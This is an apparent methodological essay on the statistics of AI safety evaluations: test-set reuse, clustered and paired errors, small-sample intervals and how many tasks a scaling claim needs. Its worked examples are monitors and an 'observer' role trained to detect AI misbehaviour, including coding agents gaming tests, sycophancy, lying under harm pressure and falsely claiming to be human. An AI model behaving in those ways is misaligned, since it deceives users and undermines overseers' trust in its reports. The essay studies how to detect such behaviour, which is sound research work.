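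The damage to a scaling claim depends on the training-set size at which researchers choose a design. If they pick the best of 20 designs separately at each size, the inflation is similar at every size and mostly cancels out when they calculate the gain. If they pick the design that does best with a million examples, the largest size, and use it at every size, luck specific to that size counts as gain. In the worst case, the full 0.02 of inflation would count as gain, in a study whose average gain is 0.03.

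Leakage can also happen when researchers respond sensibly to a bad result. After training had hurt performance on School of Reward Hacks, Quan and colleagues tried reinforcement learning instead, again without training on that source. The final AUROC was 0.018 above the untrained model's, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and they present the result as a case study. But they tried the new method because of the failure on School of Reward Hacks, so that source had already influenced the design.

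### How much reuse has biased real benchmarks

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how misleading a reused test set can become. They generated 20,000 items with 10,000 random attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the items for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half into a vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half.

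Their solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls access to the held-out data. When an analyst submits a classifier, Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the training and held-out data. If the difference is below a threshold (about 0.04 in the experiment), the analyst gets back the training accuracy and learns only that the two are close. If the difference is larger, the analyst gets the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and this uses up part of a budget. Because most answers reveal little about the held-out data, the number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false result.

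Thresholdout can protect thousands of items, but not 30 tasks. To keep the error below τ with probability 1 − β, the guarantee requires at least ln(6/β)/τ² independent samples. With 30 tasks as the samples and β = 0.05, the smallest possible τ is about 0.40, which is far too large for studying a gain of 0.03. Researchers could use Thresholdout on the items within each task, but the guarantee would then cover only new items from the same tasks.

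In theory, ordinary reuse of a test set can be very harmful. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), someone who sees the results of i models on a test set of N items can overfit by an amount that grows like √(i/N). Real benchmarks have shown much less overfitting. Researchers followed the original procedures to create new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that accuracy generally fell on the new sets, but that models with higher scores on the old sets also did better on the new ones, with little or no overfitting from reuse. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit to one leaderboard, also found little evidence of severe overfitting.

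Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the bias from tuning on the test set by training 36,000 models. In each run, they trained 30 configurations and compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points. On MRPC, a much smaller dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, it added 1.0 to 1.6 points. Model rankings barely changed on either dataset. Each run was a single random search, so the results don't cover years of reuse by many teams or searches that learn from earlier scores.

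Safety evaluations are closer in size to MRPC than to CIFAR-10, and often smaller. They also tend to report a score for every task. This may weaken one explanation for the good record of older benchmarks, that developers learn little about the test set if they respond only to clear improvements on the best average score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that with many tasks, many more models can be the best under some weighting of the scores. They prove that the number of test items needed in the worst case can then grow with the square root of the number of submitted models, not with its logarithm. Their simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks were more effective with task-level feedback than with averages alone. They leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

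Nearly all of this evidence concerns new items for an existing task, so it cannot show what happens when a team spends a year refining a predictor against the same 30 tasks and then applies it to another one. The new ImageNet test set gives some reason for concern. Its creators were trying to reproduce the same task, but accuracy was 11 to 14% lower than on the original. Fregonara and colleagues attribute the drop largely to differences between the old and new data.

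### Why re-splitting does not create tasks

When researchers have few tasks, they often rotate which ones they hold out. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of a robot-control model to detect when the robot was failing. It used six real-world tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a knife in a bowl, training the probes on three and testing them on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the six. The average AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.81. The tasks were held out only from the probes, since the robot-control model had trained on 60 demonstrations of each.

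Averaging over all 20 splits keeps the result from depending on one lucky division, because each task is unseen in ten of them, with different training tasks each time. But there are still only six tasks, with AUROCs of 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.94. Their standard deviation is about 0.12, so the standard error of the mean is 0.12/√6, or about 0.05.

Treating the 20 splits as independent results would understate the standard error. If each task had the same AUROC in every split, the 20 averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and dividing by √20 would give a standard error of 0.011. This is less than a quarter of the correct value, because the 20 averages all come from the same six numbers. With 12 tasks there would be 924 ways to divide them in half, and the understatement would be far worse.

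Repeating the training doesn't capture the differences between sources either. Quan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.895 with a spread of 0.021 over three training runs, but that spread reflects only randomness in training. For the robot monitors, halving the standard error of 0.05 would take about 24 tasks.

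## How many tasks a conclusion needs

In the imaginary study, real differences between tasks and measurement noise both add to the uncertainty of the average gain. Variances of independent quantities add, and averaging over independent tasks divides the total by the number of tasks. The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error of the average gain = √((between-task variance + noise variance) / number of tasks)

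With variances of 0.05² and 0.04², 30 tasks give a standard error of √(0.0041/30), or 0.0117. Doubling the number of items per task roughly halves the noise variance but leaves the other variance unchanged, while adding tasks reduces the contribution of both to the error. The standard deviation of the 30 measured gains already contains both variances, so the researchers can compute the error of a finished study without separating them. They do need separate estimates to decide whether the next study should have more items or more tasks.

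### The smallest gain a study can detect

By convention, a gain is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were 1.96 standard errors, the measured gain would fall below this threshold about half the time. For 80% power, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The smallest reliably detectable gain is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.033.

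The researchers also have to estimate the spread from the same 30 gains, and they may underestimate it. A t-test allows for this with a slightly larger multiplier, about 2.9 for 30 tasks, which gives 0.034. The same calculation for other numbers of tasks gives:

| Tasks | Smallest detectable gain, 200 items per task | Smallest detectable gain, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.050 |
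| 30 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 60 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| 120 | 0.017 | 0.013 |

Adding 30 more tasks with 200 items each would help slightly more than adding unlimited items to the original 30. Even spreading the same 6,000 items over 60 tasks, at 100 per task, would lower the smallest detectable gain to 0.028, while doubling the items on the original 30 would lower it only to 0.030. This depends on the noise already being smaller than the between-task spread. With 40 items per task, the noise would exceed that spread, the smallest detectable gain would be about 0.054, and adding items would be an easy way to improve the study.

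The measured gain of 0.03 in the imaginary study is significant even though it is below 0.034, because a measured gain only has to exceed 0.024. The 0.034 figure is the true gain that such a study would find four times out of five. If the true gain is 0.03, the power is about 70%. If it is 0.01, the power is about 13%, and the study finds the gain only when chance raises the measurement to more than twice the true value. A collection of small studies that report only their significant gains will therefore exaggerate the benefit of data. Small studies that find no significant gain are also weak evidence that data has no benefit, because a study with ten tasks would often miss a gain of 0.05.

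Smaller gains take many more tasks to detect. With 80% power, detecting a true gain of 0.02 takes about 83 tasks, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 324.

### Items and tasks that come in groups

Dividing by the number of tasks is correct only if the tasks are independent. Miller addresses the same problem among questions with a clustered standard error. Reading-comprehension tests, for example, ask several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get several answers wrong. To account for this, Miller starts with the ordinary variance of the average score. For every pair of questions on the same passage, he then adds the product of their deviations from the average score, divided by the square of the number of questions. If scores within a passage tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the standard error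 grows. The products cancel out if the scores are unrelated, and if the scores always agree, each passage counts as a single observation.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What grouped questions share | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
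| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ordinary formula overstates precision on DROP, giving the figure expected from a test with about nine times as many independent questions. Clustering hardly matters on RACE-H, even though both benchmarks group their questions by passage, so the size of the problem is hard to guess from a benchmark's format.

In the imaginary study, items are grouped into tasks. An analyst who treated all 6,000 items as independent would get a standard error of about 0.007, which applies only to these 30 tasks. The tasks may also be grouped. If each group has m members whose results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the researchers built their 30 tasks as ten families of three, with each family based on one scenario, and the measured gains within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error rises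 from 0.012 to 0.017, and the smallest detectable gain rises to about 0.05, partly because the spread must be estimated from only ten independent families.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of each school maths problem from a template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Scores on versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so with ten versions per template, the nine after the first added little information.

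Clustered errors address this only when there are a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tested a bootstrap version that resamples whole templates. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% of the time with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, coverage was 53% for tests that used two repositories and zero for tests that used one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests, but worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

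### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Using the same tasks at every training-set size makes gains easier to detect. Suppose tasks differ so much in difficulty that AUROCs at any one training-set size have a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks. Each average AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.018. If the researchers treat the averages at 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.026, and a gain of 0.03 looks like noise. A paired analysis computes the gain on each task first. Hard tasks are hard at both training-set sizes, so most of the difference in difficulty cancels, and the standard error is 0.012. A graph with separate error bars for each training-set size can therefore hide a clear gain.

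Miller gives a formula for the paired error in terms of the correlation between the two sets of scores:

paired error = √(error A² + error B² − 2 × correlation × error A × error B)

Pairing also reduces noise within a task, because both versions score the same 200 items. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain is 0.03 instead of about 0.04. The smallest detectable average gain then falls only from 0.034 to 0.031, because the spread between tasks is unchanged.

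Miller also calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power. The correct number is about 727, because under the example's assumptions a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference, while Miller reduces it by only a third. Far fewer tasks are needed, with 30 nearly enough to detect a gain of 0.03, because each task's measured gain already averages over 200 items. That gain has a standard deviation of 0.064, compared with about 0.29 for the difference on a single question in Miller's example.

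Outsiders can do a paired analysis only if a study publishes results for each task or item. Chandrahas (2026) describes *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, and uses it to compare nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Only overall scores were available. After a correction for making 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. A paired analysis might well have separated those models.

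### Error bars from small samples

The rule of two standard errors either side relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions for models of known accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. At these sizes, the ordinary bootstrap was also unreliable, as were clustered and paired standard errors based on the theorem.

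One reason is that the usual formula estimates the error from the measured accuracy. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for right-or-wrong data:

- **The Wilson interval** contains every true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the result, using the error that each of those accuracies would imply. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.
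- **A Bayesian interval** starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, updates on the answers, and reports the middle 95% of the updated distribution. For the same result it also runs from 84% to almost 100%.

For grouped questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size.

They call the failure of the usual intervals "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for 92.5% coverage at 100 questions. Their simulations also include many models with accuracies near 0 or 100%, where the approximation is worst. But even if the usual method is normally fine, they give good reasons to switch to the alternatives, which are about as easy to use, perform no worse on large tests, and spare evaluators from deciding whether a test is large enough for the usual method.

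The Wilson interval applies to proportions, such as the share of tasks that improve. If 24 of 30 tasks improved, the 95% interval for that share would run from 63% to 90%. An average gain over tasks isn't a proportion, so its standard interval uses the t-distribution, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.05 for 30 tasks and 2.78 for five. If gains are roughly normal, intervals that use 1.96 contain the true average about 94% of the time with 30 tasks, but only 88% with five.

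AUROC needs its own formula, which depends on the number of unsafe and safe items. The reward-hacking test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* has 40 items. Assume that 20 are unsafe and 20 are safe, and that the true AUROC, A, is 0.9. The usual formula, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, is:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (unsafe − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (safe − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (unsafe × safe)

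Q₁ is the chance that two random unsafe items both outscore one random safe item, approximated as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random unsafe item outscores two random safe ones, approximated as 2A²/(1 + A). The numerator is 0.09 + 0.155 + 0.810, or 1.055. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051, so the 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 1.00. If only ten of the 40 items were unsafe, the standard error would be 0.068.

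These figures are approximate and may be too small. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) attributes part of the formula's poor coverage to an underestimated variance. Its correction divides by each count minus one instead of the count itself, which raises 0.051 to about 0.054. *Resolving power* (2023) shows that symmetric intervals fit worse as AUROC approaches 1. In one simulation with an AUROC of 0.95 and 1% positive items, the middle 95% of results ran from 0.929 to 0.967, while the normal approximation gave 0.92 to 0.98.

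The 40 items also affect the headline comparison, an average over five evaluations. If every test set were balanced and every AUROC were 0.9, the average would have a standard error of about 0.013 from item sampling alone. The reward-hacking test would account for about two-thirds of that variance, although it has fewer than 2% of the items. Adding items to that test would be the most efficient way to make the average more precise for these five evaluations, but a claim about other kinds of misbehaviour would still rest on a sample of five.

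### Counting improvements

A sign test uses only the direction of each change, so it makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If more data made no difference, each task would be equally likely to get better or worse, and the chance that all five tasks improve would be 1/32. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme case in which all five get worse, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. No result on five tasks can therefore reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with this test. With six tasks, the p-value is 0.031 if all six improve.

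With 30 tasks, at least 21 have to improve for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05. The exact p-value is 0.043 for 21 improvements and 0.099 for 20. Papers that compare classifiers often use an approximation. For example, *Oblique and rotation double random forest* (2021) requires N/2 + 1.96√N/2 wins on N datasets. For 30 datasets this gives 20.4, which rounds up to the same 21 wins. The approximation can be slightly too lenient. *ECA-BLS* (2026) sets the threshold at 18 wins on 26 datasets, but the exact p-value for 18 wins is 0.076, so 19 are needed.

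*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares two ways of training a model to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. The main method gives the model a separate observer role, and a variant trains the assistant to answer the questions itself. The observer did better on all five benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 0.907 against 0.877, but with five evaluations the p-value is 0.0625. One of the five, WeirdChat, has two parts, about fabricated code execution and about denying being an AI. If they counted as separate tasks and the observer led on both, the p-value would be 0.031. The conclusion should not depend on that choice, especially since the two parts come from the same source and may not be independent.

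The sign test is simpler than the t-test but has lower power. If the true average gain in the imaginary study is 0.03, about 68% of measured gains will be positive, and the chance of at least 21 improvements is only about 50%, whereas the t-test has a 70% chance of detecting the gain. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise between the two. It ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses, so large changes count for more than small ones but one huge gain cannot dominate the result. *Time for a change* (2016) describes it as the recommended conventional test for comparing two classifiers across datasets, with one average difference per dataset. *Cost-Sensitive Stacking* (2023) prefers tests that don't assume normality when there are fewer than 30 datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) similarly treats the normality assumption as a problem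 with twenty datasets or fewer. These cut-offs are only rules of thumb, since a few extreme gains can distort an average even over 40 tasks.

Another option is the sign-flip test in Chandrahas's library. It keeps the size of each difference but flips the signs to see how often chance alone would give an average as large as the observed one. The library checks every combination of signs for up to 12 differences. Five tasks have 32 combinations, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is again 0.0625. The signed-rank test has the same limit. A t-test can give a much lower p-value, but it assumes that the gains follow a normal distribution, and five gains are too few to check that assumption.

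### Does more thinking improve research taste?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a result in which these problems combine. The benchmark, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and the paper estimates that human experts would score 77%. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort, when it generated relatively little text before answering, and 60% at maximum effort. Inferring from this rise that more effort improves performance has the same form as a scaling claim, although it concerns effort rather than training data.

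For a model that guesses, the score on 92 independent pairs has a standard error of 5.2 points, so anything between about 40% and 60% is within the noise. The rise of 12 points is equivalent to 11 more correct pairs. If the answers at the two effort levels were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 7.3 points and a 95% interval from −2 to 26. They are probably related, since the same model judged the same pairs, so a paired test is better. It depends on how many verdicts changed:

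| Pairs that became right | Pairs that became wrong | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.043 |
| 19 | 8 | 0.052 |

The rise is therefore significant if the verdict changed on no more than about a quarter of the pairs and the pairs are independent. The pairs are not independent, because four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and 40 of the 92 pairs contain at least one of them. A change in how a model judges one of these proposals could change several verdicts at once. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of pairs and their limited independence restrict what such comparisons can show. They also tested the 52 pairs without the four common proposals and again found a clear improvement with effort. Fable 5 scored 62% on these pairs at maximum effort, but the standard error with 52 pairs is 6.9 points, so that score is less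 than two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

Baig and colleagues ran 16 models at more than one effort level, and only Fable 5 improved in both test formats. Even if effort made no difference for any of the 16, the largest rise would be about 9 points on average, assuming independent errors and a standard error of 5.3 points for each measured change (as it would be if 25 verdicts changed). The second format, in which the model scores one proposal at a time, gives some support for a real improvement, because Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. But it uses the same pairs, so it can't rule out that extra effort happens to help on these 50 proposals. The improvement was generally smaller when the prompt asked models to give their own judgment instead of predicting a particular researcher's.

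Extra effort may well help Fable 5, but the benchmark is too small to show that it does. Detecting a true rise of 12 points with 80% power would take about 145 independent pairs if 27% of verdicts changed, and about 270 if 50% changed.

### When a few tasks are enough

Researchers with few tasks can reply that large, consistent effects don't need many. This follows from the error formula, since the number of tasks required depends on the ratio of the gain to the spread. With the imaginary study's spread and noise, detecting a true average gain of 0.10 with 80% power would take only six tasks. If five tasks gained 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. A sign test would give 0.0625, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss the result for that reason.

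In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found the same pattern when they cut large benchmarks down to small subsets. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method of selecting questions correctly ranked models two points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even random selection was right more than 90% of the time. Ten well-chosen questions could correctly rank models more than about four points apart at least 80% of the time. But Yauney and colleagues used results from up to 300 other models to help choose those questions, and a team with a new set of safety tasks would not have such results.

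Five tasks cannot reliably show that gains are "consistent", as the reply requires, because they give a poor estimate of the spread. Even if gains are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 times for 30 tasks. For example, if Quan and colleagues had happened to collect only the five sources on which training helped their reward-hacking detector, by 0.071 on average, they would have missed the drop of 0.140 on School of Reward Hacks.

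Evidence from outside the study can fill this gap. In Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, differences between repositories typically accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results. Taking 40 coding tasks from two repositories therefore lost much less precision than taking maths problems from a few templates, and was about as informative as choosing 26 tasks at random. The results of three earlier systems predicted this loss well for a typical new system. A team could use such results to justify drawing tasks from a few sources before running its own test. Safety researchers could do the same if tests of earlier predictors on many tasks had shown that data improved performance by similar amounts on every task.

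The number of tasks needed also depends on the claim. A large, precisely measured gain on one task is enough to show that more data can help, and a clear loss on one task is enough to refute the claim that it always does. Detecting an average gain of 0.03 with 80% power takes about 38 independent tasks if gains vary by 0.05 across tasks, even with 200 items per task.

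## When tasks differ in how much they gain

The estimate of 38 tasks treats the tasks as a random sample rather than a fixed set. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about the same choice for the words used in their experiments, where the words correspond to tasks and the experimental conditions to training-set sizes.

### From words to tasks

The thought experiment about nouns and verbs comes from Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), which named the problem. The two experimenters go wrong because they treat their words as a fixed factor, not a random one. A factor is random if its levels are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes the same point about syllogisms. Psychologists who test people on a few syllogisms usually want to learn about syllogisms in general, so they should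 treat the syllogisms as a random factor too.

The usual test averaged each participant's results over all the words and compared the difference between conditions with the variation between participants. Its result is a ratio called F1. A second test averages over participants instead and uses the variation between words, which gives F2. Each test ignores one source of error, so Clark proposed a statistic that combines them:

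min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

If F1 and F2 are both 6, min F′ is 3. The threshold for significance is roughly 4 when there are many participants and words, so the effect passes both separate tests but fails the combined one. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, the separate tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The combined test was too strict when there was little variation between words, or when the effect hardly varied between participants.

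Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) replied in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* that many researchers had misunderstood Clark. If an experimenter carefully matches the words in the two conditions, or rotates the same words through both, differences between words largely cancel and the test over participants is enough.

A scaling study uses the same tasks at every training-set size. This pairing cancels differences in the tasks' difficulty, which statisticians call random intercepts, but not differences in how much each task gains, which they call random slopes. The between-task spread of 0.05 in the imaginary study is a spread of slopes.

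Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, calculated how variation between stimuli affects power in five common designs. When every participant responds to every stimulus, adding participants typically doesn't bring power close to 100%. Power levels off at a maximum that depends on the sample of stimuli and can be low. In the imaginary study, items correspond to participants and tasks to stimuli. If the true average gain is 0.03, a t-test on 30 tasks has a maximum power of 89%, even with unlimited items. With ten tasks the maximum is about 40%, and with five about 18%.

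In psychology, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time experiments, for example 40 participants and 40 stimuli. Showing five stimuli to 320 people would also give 1,600 observations, but with a much lower ceiling on power if the effect varies between stimuli. The 1,600 figure is no guide for safety researchers, because it comes from two word-recognition experiments and nobody knows whether AUROC gains vary between tasks to a similar degree.

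### Training a model to report on itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* illustrates these ideas well because it reports results for each task, and the results often differ between tasks. The study adds a third role, the observer, to the usual user and assistant roles in Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Because the two share the same weights, the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's answers, while an outside monitor has only the text.

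The researchers first trained the observer on example answers from two datasets of 24,950 examples each. In one, the observer gets a user's prompt and predicts something about the assistant's reply before the assistant writes it, such as its opening phrase. To get the correct answers, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write questions and answers that fit at least four of them. In the other dataset, a hidden instruction gives the assistant a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer gets the prompt and the reply but not the instruction, and answers the sort of question a reviewer would ask, such as whether the reply followed the user's formatting request.

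The researchers then train the observer with reinforcement learning, in which it reasons before answering and is rewarded for accuracy. For one type of question, the observer predicts how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the prompt were edited in a particular way. The researchers sample replies to the edited prompt and compare the observed frequency with the prediction. Reinforcement learning raised the average AUROC of reasoned answers from 0.719 to 0.823. The headline figure of 0.907 is for immediate answers, scored by the probability that the observer assigns to each option.

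During both stages, the researchers trained the assistant to keep answering as it had before, because otherwise the observer might learn to describe an assistant that no longer existed. They also trained two larger models, which had no access to Qwen's weights, on the observer's first-stage data. Both had average AUROCs below 0.69, which is fairly strong evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights and not just from the training data.

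The study tests the observer on five evaluations:

| Evaluation | Items | What the observer must detect | Origin of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,500 | The assistant changed its verdict on a personal dilemma to match the user's | Anecdotes from an online forum |
| Harm-pressure lies | 146 | The assistant gave an answer it did not believe because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | 73 lies and 73 honest answers to science questions |
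| Reward hacking | 40 | A coding agent's next action games the tests | Two moments from each of 20 runs |
| WeirdChat | 400 | The assistant claimed to have run code, or to be human | 200 items for each claim |
| Value leakage | 262 | An irrelevant consequence, such as a donation, would shift a numerical estimate | Variations on nine estimation questions |

Some of these evaluations can show less than their item counts suggest. All 262 value-leakage items come from nine questions, such as how many spots all the world's giraffes have. Most of the prompts for the claim to be human derive from a single transcript. The researchers could find only 73 lies among about 4,000 usable cases, because the assistant usually answered truthfully even when it recognised that it should refuse.

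The evaluations are held out in that none of their data appears in training, but their subjects are not entirely new. The researchers' catalogue of 500 hidden traits includes intentional dishonesty, and the questions about those traits cover truthfulness, manipulation and how the assistant represents itself. Supporting a claim about behaviours unrelated to anything in training would require other evaluations.

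### AUROC rises with training data

The study plots AUROC on each of the five evaluations, and the average across them, against the number of answer tokens the observer has trained on. The average rises smoothly, and at first the rise is log-linear, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount of AUROC. The researchers conclude that more training data can improve accuracy.

The full run covers 3.46 million tokens in 350 steps. The horizontal axis is linear up to 0.5 million tokens and logarithmic after that, so the logarithmic part spans a factor of about seven, which is a short range for a log-linear trend. The researchers describe only the initial part of the curve as log-linear, so their description doesn't support a forecast for ten times as much data.

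The points appear to be checkpoints from one training run, not separately trained observers. This is less of a problem because the observer trained on each example only once, so further training always meant new data, and because the learning rate stayed constant, so the early checkpoints did not miss out on a final stage of smaller adjustments. But one run cannot show how much the curve depends on the choice and order of examples. The researchers doubled the maximum length of a training example after step 150, so the later data may differ from the earlier data in more than quantity. The curve also starts from a model that had never used the observer role, so some of the early rise may come from learning an unfamiliar format.

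An appendix repeats the training on each dataset alone. The curves for both datasets and for the even mix rise steadily, with final averages of 0.878 for behaviour prediction, 0.890 for hidden traits and 0.907 for the mix, although the main text gives 0.904 for the mix. It is much less certain that the mix is best than that all three improve. Item sampling alone gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.013, and the difference between two averages has a similar standard error if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The mix leads hidden traits by 0.017, which is only slightly more than one standard error, and that error doesn't include variation across tasks or training runs.

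### Two training mixes for activation oracles

The researchers also tested whether their data would improve an activation oracle. They trained two oracles with the same method, one on an existing data mix (mostly questions about the user and surrounding text) and the other on the observer's first-stage data. Both read activations from the assistant after observer training. I calculated the last column below, which shows the average difference when one evaluation is left out.

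| Evaluation | Existing mix | Observer data | Difference | Average difference without this evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.829 | 0.763 | −0.066 | −0.024 |
| Harm-pressure lies | 0.914 | 0.903 | −0.011 | −0.038 |
| Reward hacking | 0.808 | 0.950 | +0.142 | −0.076 |
| WeirdChat | 0.856 | 0.712 | −0.144 | −0.005 |
| Value leakage | 0.838 | 0.755 | −0.083 | −0.020 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.817 | −0.032 | |

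The researchers conclude that "at least for these checkpoints" their mix is less effective for training activation oracles. The average difference and four of the five individual differences are in that direction. How far the conclusion generalizes depends on whether we treat the five evaluations as fixed or as a sample from a larger set.

If the five tasks are a sample, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences, 0.108, divided by √5, which gives 0.048. With five tasks the t-distribution's multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −0.17 to +0.10. A t-test gives a p-value of 0.54. The result is compatible with either a large average loss or a sizeable average gain from the observer data.

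Someone choosing a mix for one new kind of misbehaviour needs a different range. A prediction interval is a range expected to contain the result on a single new task, and it has to allow for the new task's own deviation as well as for the uncertainty of the average:

confidence interval = average ± multiplier × standard deviation × √(1/n)

prediction interval = average ± multiplier × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

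For the two oracles, the prediction interval runs from about −0.36 to +0.30. An interval this wide is almost useless for a decision, but it accurately reflects how little we can predict about a sixth result from five that differ so much. It applies to the difference measured on an evaluation of similar size, so the interval for the true difference would be somewhat narrower.

As the number of tasks n grows, the confidence interval narrows towards a single point, because 1/n goes to zero. The prediction interval can't become narrower than about two standard deviations either side of the average, because tasks differ in how much they gain, however many are tested. In the imaginary study, the confidence interval for the average gain is 0.01 to 0.05, while the prediction interval for the true gain on a new task is roughly −0.08 to +0.14. If a paper reports only the confidence interval, readers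 may expect a gain on their own task.

If the five evaluations are treated as fixed, the only uncertainty counted is from sampling the items within them. The study doesn't report the size of every test it rebuilt for the retrained assistant. If the rebuilt tests were the same size as the originals, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.015 to 0.02, depending on how strongly the two oracles' errors are correlated. The loss of 0.032 would then be about 1.6 to 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is borderline evidence even for the narrow claim that the observer data is worse on average for these evaluations.

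The results better support the claim that the two mixes have different strengths. The losses on WeirdChat and sycophancy are far larger than sampling error on hundreds of items. The gain on reward hacking is less certain. With 20 items of each kind, its standard error would be 0.06 to 0.08, so the gain is roughly two standard errors from zero. The conclusion is sensibly qualified with "for these checkpoints", since another training run could give different numbers, but it also needs to be limited to these evaluations.

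### Leaving out one task

Repeating an analysis with each task removed in turn is an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on one of them. The average difference between the oracles stays negative every time, but its size varies widely. The loss nearly disappears when WeirdChat is removed and more than doubles when reward hacking is removed. In the latter case the 95% interval is −0.16 to +0.01, so the loss on the four remaining evaluations is close to statistically significant.

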